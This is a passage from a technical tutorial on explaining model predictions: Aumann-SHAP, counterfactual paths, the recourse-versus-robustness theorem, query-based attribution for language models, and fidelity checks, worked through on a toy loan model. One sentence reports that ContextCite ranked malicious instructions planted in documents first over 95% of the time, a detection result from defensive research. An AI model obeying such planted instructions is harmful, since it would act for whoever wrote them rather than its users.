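The feature with the smallest overshoot $h$ relative to $g$ crosses last and gets all the points that depend on both conditions. A search for the nearest counterfactual makes every overshoot as small as it can, leaving only a rounding unit or the solver's safety margin. If the loan model required an income above 50 instead of at least 50, the nearest counterfactual in whole numbers would have an income of 51, and the credit would change from 4 and 0 to 2.5 and 1.5.

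Path credit is therefore a poor way to explain a counterfactual that stops at the boundary. An end point well inside the approved region is safer, because a small shift there is less likely to change the order of the crossings. The path used by BB-LIG, the attribution map for images, already extends well past the boundary. Shapley values don't need this precaution, because moving the end point changes them only if it changes the model's output on one of the hybrid inputs.

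### Aumann-SHAP: dividing each change into steps

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, propose a method that lies between these two rules. It first separates what each feature does alone from what the features do together, and then divides only the joint part by small steps:

1. Let $V(T)$ be the gain when only the features in $T$ have changed. For every set $u$ of changed features, compute the interaction

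$$\phi_u = \sum_{T \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u| - |T|}\, V(T).$$

2. Divide each feature's move into $m$ equal steps, and query the model at every point of the resulting grid.
3. Compute the interaction at each grid point. For two features that have completed fractions $t_1$ and $t_2$ of their moves, it is

$$r(t_1, t_2) = g(t_1, t_2) - g(t_1, 0) - g(0, t_2) + g(0, 0),$$

where $g$ is the model's output.

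4. Treat every step as a separate player, and compute the steps' Shapley values. The value of a set of steps is the interaction at the grid point they lead to.
5. Add up the values of each feature's steps, and add the feature's effect alone.

For our applicant, income alone contributes 1 point and the debt ratio alone contributes 0, so the interaction is $4 - 1 - 0 = 3$ points. The last two steps of the method determine how these 3 points are split between the two features.

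Because only the number of completed steps for each feature matters, the calculation can group sets of steps by grid point. With $k$ changed features and $m$ steps per feature, this requires querying $(m+1)^k$ grid points instead of $2^{km}$ sets. Four features with five steps each need 1,296 queries, while six features with ten steps each need almost 1.8 million.

With one step per feature, the interaction appears only once every feature has changed, so all of them get equal shares. The result is the ordinary Shapley value. With many steps in random order, the features advance at about the same pace and stay close to the straight path. If $r$ has continuous first derivatives, the shares converge to

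$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial t_i}(\tau, \dots, \tau)\, d\tau,$$

which is Integrated Gradients applied to the interaction. For the model $x_1 x_2^2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, one step gives each feature 1/2, and the limit is 1/3 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split biased, but it is wrong only if one has already decided that the path integral is the right answer.

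They leave tree ensembles outside the theorem, although the method still runs on them. The loan model shows what can happen.

| Steps per feature | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 to 15 | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| 23 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 3.92 | 0.08 |
| Straight path | 4 | 0 |

With 11 steps or fewer, the debt ratio falls below 30 only at its last step, so the grid cannot show that the debt ratio crosses its threshold before income does. Belahcen and Mussard suggest adding steps until the shares change by less than 0.1 percentage points for, say, three refinements in a row. Starting from one step, this rule stops at 4 steps and returns 2.5 and 1.5. Starting from 10, which they recommend for boosted trees, it stops at 15 and returns 3.28 and 0.72. Neither result is close to the limit. For a tree model, the crossing sum gives the limit directly.

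The method also does not reliably give more credit to a feature that enables an interaction early, although the paper that introduced it argues that such a feature deserves more credit and gets it. In the loan model, the debt ratio passes its threshold first, but its share shrinks towards zero as the steps get finer. Similarly, in $x_1 x_2^2$, $x_1$ is ahead of $x_2^2$ all along the path but gets the smaller share.

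### What the Aumann-SHAP experiments found

On the German Credit data, Belahcen and Mussard explained the case of an applicant whose score had to rise from 0.144 to at least 0.8. The score was the lowest of the predictions from a logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees. A counterfactual from Growing Spheres changed four features and raised the score by 0.657.

| Changed feature | Equal split | Five steps |
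|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

Much of the shift comes from the interaction between the checking account and credit history, whose shares go from 0.066 each to 0.114 and 0.018, respectively. (Credit history's contribution here is negative in the text but positive in the table.) Across 138 rejected applicants, the two rules ranked the changed features differently in 17 cases (12.3%). This rate measures only how often the rules disagree, although Belahcen and Mussard treat it as a measure of faithfulness.

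A fifth of a step towards having a checking account also has no clear meaning. For categories, the paper proposes mixing the model's outputs at the two end values. But if both features are yes-or-no, as in its introductory example, the mixed interaction is $\phi_u t_1 t_2$, which is symmetric and so always splits equally. The unequal shares suggest that, for at least one feature, the experiment queried the models with fractional values that no applicant could have.

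The heart disease example compares a healthy patient with a sick one who has higher cholesterol, a lower maximum heart rate and a larger change on the exercise electrocardiogram. Equal splitting divides the three-way interaction of 0.0103 into 0.0034 for each feature, while Aumann-SHAP gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two features 0.0069 and 0.0077. Belahcen and Mussard say that this corrects a sign error that could misdirect treatment. That claim seems far too strong, because the negative value is only cholesterol's share of one small interaction, not its whole effect, and there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

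The digit experiment at least tests the attributions against the classifier. It turns an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing 109 pixels in the order each rule ranks them.

| Ranking | Pixels until the probability of "7" reaches 0.5 | Until it reaches 0.9 | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-SHAP, ten steps | 4 | 6 | 0.893 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 5 | 6 | 0.892 |
| Size of the pixel's change | 14 | 21 | 0.582 |

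The paper's headline claim of 3.5 times fewer edits compares Aumann-SHAP with the last row, but ordinary Shapley values achieve almost all of that improvement. The remaining difference is one pixel on one pair of images, and both sets of values are estimated from random orders, so it could easily be noise.

### Counterfactual paths by permutation

The methods above need a finished counterfactual. Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths*, look for combinations of features that change many predictions across a dataset. Their method, CPATH, works as follows:

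1. Pick a random feature and shuffle its values among all the cases.
2. Query the model, and compute the share of predictions that have changed.
3. If the share exceeds a threshold, save the sequence of shuffled features as a counterfactual path. Otherwise, shuffle another feature as well, up to a maximum of $k$.
4. After many repetitions, add $k - l + 1$ to the link between every two consecutive features in a saved path of length $l$, so that short paths count more.
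5. Compute each feature's importance from the weights of the links that lead to it.

A user can restrict the sequences to a graph of known relationships, such as interactions between proteins. On a diabetes dataset, shuffling glucose as the first step changed over 20% of predictions on average, and shuffling pedigree (a measure of family history), glucose, body mass and age, in that order, changed over 40%.

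The paths show which features act together, but they are less useful as an attribution. Taken literally, step 4 gives no weight to a single-feature path, because the path contains no link, even though that feature alone changed enough predictions. Shuffling also creates unrealistic combinations of feature values. In simulations with correlated features, CPATH agreed slightly less well than SHAP with the random forest's own importance scores. Pfeifer and colleagues only sketch a version for single predictions, which would try likely paths on one case using values from the training data.

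### Why reliable advice cannot always be stable

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can guarantee, for every model, both that its attributions always point towards a successful change and that similar people get similar advice.

Suppose that a person with input $x$ can move at most a distance $\delta$, within a set $C(x)$ of permitted inputs. A utility $u(x, y)$ measures how good it is to move from $x$ to $y$, and the person is satisfied if it reaches $\tau$. The successful changes lead to the inputs

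$$T(x) = \{\, y \in C(x) : \|y - x\| \le \delta,\; u(x, y) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

An attribution $a(x)$ is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever $T(x)$ is non-empty, it points from $x$ towards some $y$ in $T(x)$, so that $a(x) = \alpha (y - x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$. It is *robust* if it is continuous in $x$. A counterfactual $y$ also counts as an attribution, because it defines the vector $y - x$.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

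- The person can move freely, can change at most a fixed number of features, or can move only in certain directions.
- The utility depends only on the model's outputs at $x$ and $y$. Some pair of outputs satisfies the person, but staying at the first of them does not.
- The input space contains a line segment longer than $\delta$, and a person anywhere on it may move to any other point on it, as far as $C(x)$ is concerned.

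Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose people want to raise the output by 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Only moving left works when $x$ is below −0.75, so the attribution must be negative there, and only moving right works above 0.75, where it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, and at that point it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

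In our loan model, a difference of 2 in income can cause the same kind of jump. Suppose two applicants have incomes of 26 and 24, and both have a debt ratio of 40 and 1 year in the job. We again count a thousand of income and a percentage point of debt as one unit each. For the applicant with an income of 26, the nearest counterfactual is to earn 24 more and lower the debt ratio by 11, a total of 35 units. For the applicant with an income of 24, reaching the same income and debt ratio would take 37 units, so the nearest counterfactual is to lower the debt ratio by 36 and leave income unchanged.

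The theorem establishes only that problematic models exist. If everyone could reach the same approved input, pointing all of them towards it would satisfy both conditions. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the nearest counterfactual is continuous provided that the model is continuous, that people can move freely, and that the set of approved inputs is convex, as it is for a linear model. The loan model's approved set is not convex, because the refused applicant with income 45 and a debt ratio of 16.5 lies halfway between two approved applicants.

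Under mild conditions, the nearest counterfactual is continuous wherever it is unique. Inputs with several equally near counterfactuals are rare in the sense that they usually fill no volume, but everyone near such an input is still close to someone who gets very different advice. Explaining the model in terms of more abstract features can help if the model is linear in them. The problem also does not arise for an attribution that only explains a prediction, since it need not point towards a successful change. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are continuous in the paper's examples but fail to provide recourse at some inputs.

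Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse over robustness when it is impossible to have both. They also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one, because a set can change gradually where a single direction has to jump. The applicants with incomes of 24 and 26 would then each get both options.

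## Explaining language models reached only through an interface

A bank that rents a language model to read loan files can only query it, and querying it differs from querying a scoring model. The input is text, so a path between two inputs cannot pass through a point halfway between "approved" and "refused". The output is also text, usually sampled at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Providers may withhold the probabilities behind the answers, and they typically charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word.

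One can still delete parts of the prompt to get an attribution, or rewrite them to get a counterfactual. Computing an attribution first requires a number to divide among the parts of the prompt.

### Turning an answer into a number

If the interface gives access to token probabilities, the natural choice is the probability of the original answer under the altered prompt. For an answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_k$, this is

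$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

This number has no sampling noise, but it covers only the exact wording. If a deletion makes the model write "declined" instead of "refused", $p$ falls although the decision is the same. Asking for a one-word answer largely avoids this problem and is also possible with more interfaces. Scoring a whole paragraph requires an interface that accepts a fixed answer and returns its probability, whereas a list of the most likely next tokens is often enough for one word.

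If the interface doesn't return probabilities, one can ask the same question $m$ times and count how often the answer agrees with the original. The standard error of this rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For $p = 0.5$, it is 0.16 with 10 answers and 0.05 with 100. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero removes most of the noise but turns the model into a step function. A deletion that lowers the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.6 then seems to have no effect, because approval is still the more likely answer.

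Using queries to test new deletions is usually better than repeating old ones. Suppose we send 2,000 queries, each with a random half of the sentences deleted, and get one answer to each. Any given sentence is present in about 1,000 of them and absent from about 1,000, so the standard error of the difference in approval rates is at most $\sqrt{0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000} = 0.022$.

For long answers, a second model can act as a judge and score how closely the new answer agrees with the original. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its biases affect the attribution. If it scores long answers higher, any sentence that makes the answers longer gets credit. Its scores can also be noisy, and each one requires another query.

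### ContextCite: a sparse linear fit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute an answer to the documents supplied with a question. Their method is close to LIME without the distance weights:

1. Split the documents into $d$ segments, usually sentences.
2. Draw $n$ random deletions that keep each segment with probability 1/2.
3. For each deletion $k$, query the model for the probability $p_k$ of the original answer.
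4. Fit a linear model to the logits of these probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big( \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{kj} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|,$$

where $v_{kj}$ is 1 if deletion $k$ keeps segment $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ are the attributions.

The penalty $\lambda$ sets most weights to zero, which suits the task because an answer often depends on only a few sentences. The fit can therefore work with fewer queries than there are sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for 98 sentences.

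Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarisation. They measured how far the answer's log probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five top-ranked sentences, and how well the weights predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. When they planted malicious instructions in the documents, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

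The weights show which sentences led the model to its answer, but those sentences may not support it. A sentence that the model misread can get a high weight, so the method is useful for finding errors but unsuitable as a source of citations.

A linear fit cannot fully capture redundancy between sentences. Suppose two sentences in a loan file state the applicant's income, one in a payslip and one in a letter from the employer. The model approves with probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time gives both an attribution of zero. Fitting a linear model to random deletions gives each 0.4 on the probability scale, because the other is missing half the time. These attributions are more sensible, but the linear model predicts 1.1 with both sentences, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with neither. It explains two thirds of the variance ($R^2 = 0.67$).

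Random deletion also tests the model on heavily cut prompts. If a prompt has 100 sentences, about 96% of the queries keep between 40 and 60 of them, so the weights describe the model's behaviour on prompts with about half their sentences missing better than on the full prompt.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: interactions among segments

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says an actor "never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive credit each, although the praise comes from the combination. SPEX looks for such combinations by writing the model's output as a sum over sets of segments:

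$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Here $S$ is the set of segments kept, and the Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of the segments in $T$. In the income example, the coefficient of the empty set is 0.7, and the coefficients of the payslip, the letter and the pair are each −0.2. These four coefficients reproduce all four probabilities exactly, and the pair's coefficient accounts for the one third of the variance that the linear model missed.

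With 100 segments, over 79 million sets have at most five members. SPEX finds the important ones without checking each:

1. Query the model on groups of deletions chosen so that a small Fourier transform sorts the coefficients into 256 bins and adds up those in the same bin. Few coefficients are large, so many bins contain just one large coefficient.
2. Repeat each group with certain segments switched from kept to deleted or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched segments, so the pattern of sign changes reveals the set. An error-correcting code determines which segments to switch, which keeps the number of repeats small and tolerates some noise.
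3. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the remaining bins again.

The number of queries for $n$ segments is about $3 \cdot 2^8 \cdot 5 \cdot \log n$. For 100 segments, this is about 25,000 with a base-2 logarithm, while *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly 20,000.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that if a set has a large Fourier coefficient, the sets with one member fewer usually do too (over 80% of them on average). ProxySPEX uses boosted trees, which learn such patterns well because they add one split at a time. It queries the model with random parts of the input deleted, fits the trees to the outputs and reads the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are usually enough. A final regression on the same queries can refine them.

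Butler and colleagues measured $R^2$ on 1,000 new random deletions per example, with budgets of 2 to 8 times $n \log_2 n$ queries. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear fit. At these budgets SPEX was competitive with the linear fit only at the upper end. The models were DistilBERT, the image-text model CLIP and small Llama 3 models. (The main text gives the Llama models 8 billion parameters, the appendix 3 billion.)

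These gains are in predicting the model's output when parts of the input are deleted at random. For plain Shapley values, Fumagalli and colleagues report that ProxySPEX beats KernelSHAP only below about five queries per feature and is comparable above that. Like any uncorrected tree surrogate, it can also stay biased no matter how many queries it uses. Its main advantage is therefore finding interactions.

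Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, then asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. According to SPEX, the two mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", lowered the logit of "true". This suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but the evidence comes from a single prompt.

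The text experiments for all three methods used token probabilities. However, the fitting steps need only one number per query, and Butler and colleagues also fitted ProxySPEX to plain accuracy on 120 exam questions. Fitting to agreement rates requires dropping ContextCite's logit, because it is infinite at 0 and 1. Small interactions also become hard to detect. With 2,000 single answers, a directly estimated coefficient has a standard error of up to 0.011, and the largest of 79 million coefficients containing only noise would be about 0.06. The pair in the income example would still stand out, but an interaction a quarter as strong would not.

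### What the queries cost

A prompt of 3,000 tokens might contain 100 sentences. For 100 segments, 2,000 queries are about three times $n \log_2 n$, which is within the range tested for ProxySPEX. At full length, these queries total 6 million input tokens. The table uses an illustrative round price of 5 dollars per million input tokens, and the costs scale in proportion to the actual list price.

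| Method | Queries | Input tokens | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, smallest budget tested | 32 | 96,000 | 0.48 |
| Deleting one sentence at a time | 101 | 303,000 | 1.52 |
| ContextCite, largest budget tested | 256 | 768,000 | 3.84 |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | 6 million | 30 |
| SPEX | 20,000 | 60 million | 300 |

Removing half of the sentences roughly halves the cost of the random-deletion methods. Output tokens add to the cost, especially if the model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 2,000 queries produce 2 million output tokens, which providers usually charge for at a higher rate than input tokens.

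Thirty dollars is reasonable for a disputed loan but not for every decision. It is cheaper to use a small model to discard sentences that seem irrelevant, then query the expensive model only about the rest. *AttriBoT* (2024) finds that this saves time but loses some fidelity, and that the loss depends on the small model's size and how much of the text it keeps.

### Counterfactual texts written by another model

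The number of possible edits to a text is enormous, and most produce nonsense. A second language model can propose readable ones:

1. Query the explained model several times to establish its usual answer.
2. Give the second model the text, this answer and the desired one, and ask for several minimal edits.
3. Submit each edited text to the explained model in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer cannot influence it.
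4. In the edits that change the answer, undo one change at a time and keep each reversal that leaves the new answer in place.

Random variation in a model's answers can make a useless edit look valid. If the model gives the other answer 10% of the time anyway, at least one of 20 useless edits will seem to work in 88% of searches. Querying the selected text five more times and accepting the edit only if most of those queries return the other answer gives any given useless edit less than a 1% chance of passing this check.

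A common measure of minimality is closeness:

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}.$$

Replacing one word in an eight-word sentence gives a similarity of 0.875 if we count in words. Another measure is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning. This measure can be misleading, because a counterfactual often has to change the meaning. Fluency can be measured by perplexity, which is low if a separate language model assigns high probability to each word given the words before it. Commonplace wording also lowers perplexity, so it is best to compare the edited text's perplexity with the original's.

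None of these measures shows that a smaller edit would have failed.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Instead of searching for a counterfactual, one can ask the explained model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this with seven models. They described people and houses by two to four features and asked whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a person had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could query a model on every input and find the true nearest counterfactual.

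When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed far more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but they overshot the nearest one by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance on the three tasks. To make a house expensive, o3 set every feature to its largest permitted value in 46% of cases.

When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows how often the models found a true nearest counterfactual with this prompt.

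| Model | Income (%) | House prices (%) | Heart disease (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

Unstable answers explain little of this failure. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates in a separate test. None of 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B contained an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the changed input. Instructing the model to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

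In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report much better results for larger models. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews, and short texts from which a given statement did or did not follow. The table shows some results with their basic prompt, which also asks for minimal changes.

| Model | Valid, reviews (%) | Valid, inference (%) | Closeness, reviews |
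|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 22 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 87 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 7B | 65 | 80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 94 | 0.78 |

Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with ability, but their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters. The two studies also used different tasks. A model can make a negative review positive by replacing every negative word, and closeness does not show whether replacing half of them would have been enough. With a table of numbers, the model has to identify its own threshold.

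Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked. Averaged over all models and both tasks, validity was 63% with the list and 62% without it, but it fell by up to 11 points for the two largest Qwen models. These figures only partly support their claim that listing the words first lowered validity.

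All of these models are at least a generation old, so newer ones may do better, but checking takes only a few queries. A model's unprompted counterfactual is usually valid, so it is a good starting point for a search. For a loan file with numbers in it, one can restore each feature to its original value where possible and bisect the rest, as with any other black box.

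## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. No single number measures fidelity, so it is best to start with the checks that take the least computation and run the others only on explanations that pass.

### Completeness and repeated runs

The first check on an attribution is the *completeness gap*, the difference between what the attributions add up to and what they should add up to:

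$$\Big|\, \sum_{j} a_j - \big[f(x) - f(x')\big] \Big| .$$

Checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output takes two queries. A large gap reveals numerical integration on a tree, or too much smoothing. A gap of zero is much less informative, because very different attributions can have the same total. From the refused to the approved loan applicant, the Shapley values for income, debt ratio and years in the job are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and the crossing sum gives 1, 3 and 1. Both add up to 5, and so would an attribution that gave all 5 points to years in the job. Some methods also force the total to be right, so KernelSHAP's gap is zero even if it has evaluated far too few feature sets.

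If a method samples at random, the next check is to run it several times with different random seeds. Over $R$ runs, the standard deviation for feature $j$ is

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \big(a_j^{(r)} - \bar a_j\big)^2},$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the average over the runs. If the averages of two features differ by less than a few times $s_j/\sqrt{R}$, their order may be chance.

Running an explanation method repeatedly reveals noise but not bias. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives the refused applicant the same zero attributions in every run. TreeSHAP is deterministic, so its attributions also stay the same, whichever value function it uses.

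### Other references and the error of a surrogate

The third check repeats the attribution with other defensible reference inputs and records the largest total change:

$$\max_{r,s} \sum_{j} \big| a_j(x; x'^{(r)}) - a_j(x; x'^{(s)}) \big| .$$

The refused applicant's Shapley values change by 6 points in total when the reference is an applicant with zero for every feature instead of the approved applicant, so a reader has to know which reference an attribution uses. Similar attributions from different references don't prove that the references are good choices, since they may all share a flaw.

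A local surrogate such as LIME's linear model needs a further test. We draw new inputs $z$ from the same neighbourhood, with the same weights $\pi(z)$, and compare the surrogate $g$ with the model:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - \bar f\,\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means that the surrogate predicts every new output. The best linear model for the eight hybrids of our two applicants reaches only 0.81, because it cannot represent the interaction between income and the debt ratio.

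The test cannot show whether the neighbourhood is sensible. For example, the model always returns 0 close to the refused applicant, so a constant surrogate makes no errors there (and $R^2$ is undefined). The test also cannot show which of two features the model uses if they always change together in the sample.

### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

A *deletion curve* tests the ranking of the features. We replace them with their reference values one after another, starting with the most important, and query the model each time. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements, the average output is

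$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A good ranking makes this average low for a high prediction and high for a low prediction, such as our refusal. An *insertion curve* starts from the reference and restores the explained values in the same order. Both curves depend only on the ranking of the attributions, so 2.5, 1.5 and 1 score the same as 100, 2 and 1. Both also use hybrid inputs, so a sharp change in output may only mean that one of these inputs was unrealistic.

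*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out another flaw in deletion tests. Two reviews may differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. Deleting that word leaves the same text. If the model classifies this text as positive, the deletion changes the prediction only for the second review, so the test counts "good" as unimportant in the first.

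*Infidelity*, a measure that Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does take the sizes into account. For replacements by reference values, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_S \Big[ \Big( \sum_{j \in S} a_j - \big[ f(x) - f(x^{S}) \big] \Big)^2 \Big],$$

where $S$ is a random set of features and $x^{S}$ is the input after those features have taken their reference values. It is zero if the attributions predict the effect of every replacement, which is impossible when features interact. For our two applicants, with all eight sets equally likely, the lowest possible infidelity is 0.70. The attributions that achieve it are 2.125, 1.125 and 0.625, and they add up to 3.875 instead of 5. An attribution therefore cannot always be complete and have the lowest infidelity.

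Benchmarks often use a fourth measure, the correlation across features between a feature's attribution and the effect of changing that feature alone. For the refused applicant, those effects are 1, 0 and 1. The table compares four ways of attributing the 5-point difference and averages over ties in the ranking.

| Attribution (income, debt ratio, years) | Completeness gap (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Deletion average (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
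|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (2.5, 1.5, 1) | 0 | 1.13 | 3.33 | 0.19 |
| Crossing sum (1, 3, 1) | 0 | 2.25 | 2.50 | −1.00 |
| One change at a time (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Everything to years (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 7.25 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The last attribution is nonsense, yet it is complete, scores the same as the crossing sum on deletion and does better than the Shapley values on correlation. Three features are very few for a correlation, but the problem is general. Attributions score better on a metric when they rest on the same comparisons as the metric. Infidelity and deletion use hybrid inputs, as Shapley values do. None of these measures tests whether the crossing sum is right about the path between the two applicants.

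Ge and colleagues propose a test that can reverse the verdict. It changes only the features that an explanation has selected, searches for values that change the prediction, and divides the number of successes by the total distance:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{cf}} \neq \hat y_i\big]}{\sum_i d\big(x_i, x_i^{\text{cf}}\big)} .$$

The Shapley values rank income highest, but our applicant can't get the loan at any income while his debt ratio is 40. The crossing sum ranks the debt ratio highest, and lowering it to 4 gets him the loan. Ge and colleagues report that their score agreed best with the known answer when they explained a logistic regression, a differentiable model.

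### Checking a counterfactual

The first check on a counterfactual is to run it once through the deployed model, not a surrogate or a solver's copy of the trees. This shows whether the counterfactual produces the intended prediction, but not whether a smaller change would also have done so.

The second check allows for small errors, since an applicant who aims for an income of 50 may end up at 49.5. We add random errors $e$ to the counterfactual and estimate how often the desired result survives:

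$$P\big(f(x' + e) = y'\big).$$

If the errors in income and debt ratio are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the nearest counterfactual, income 50 with a debt ratio of 29, succeeds only 42% of the time. Income 52 with a ratio of 28 succeeds 96% of the time, although it is only 14% farther from the applicant. Searches for the nearest counterfactual tend to produce fragile advice because they stop right at the boundary.

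The third check is to train $M$ new models, for instance on random resamples of the training data, and count how many still give the desired result:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[ f_m(x') = y' \big].$$

If retraining moves both thresholds at random with a standard deviation of 2, the nearest counterfactual stays valid in 35% of the new models and the one with a margin in 71%. A margin does not help if retraining removes a rule altogether. Lowering the debt ratio to 0 protects against small errors, but if few training cases support tree 3's bonus for ratios below 5, some retrained ensembles may not contain that bonus. Benchmarks such as CEL measure validity on the model that the search used, so high validity there does not address this risk.

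Retraining on resampled data also doesn't account for a new lending policy or a change in the economy. However, a lender can keep the counterfactuals it has sent out and test them again whenever it updates the model. An outsider can't retrain the model and has to rely on the first two checks.

### A benchmark that includes tree ensembles

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied metrics of this kind to 32 classification datasets. They explained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models, the last two of which are piecewise constant. For each dataset, they picked up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and another five that all three got wrong.

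They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean. The table shows the range of average scores on correctly classified cases across groups of models with similar accuracy. Faithfulness here is the correlation measure described above. Selectivity is a deletion score, and average sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.

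| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (1 is best) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation's high faithfulness is expected because, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, it measures nearly the same thing as the faithfulness metric. The three methods score almost the same on selectivity. LIME was the most stable method in most groups but also the least faithful, so a method's stability does not show that its explanations are faithful.

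The results for KernelSHAP probably reflect the number of samples more than Shapley values themselves. Each explanation used 200 samples, which is five per feature with 40 features and fewer than one per feature for the dataset with 1,776. Much of the measured sensitivity may therefore be sampling noise. Running KernelSHAP twice on the same input would have shown how much.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the dataset affects explanations more than the accuracy of the model does. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and how widely an explanation spreads credit among them. But the maximum value of their measure of spread is the logarithm of the number of features, so some correlation is built in. Their tables also pool the three model types, so they don't show whether the metrics behave differently for trees.

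### Models built with a known answer

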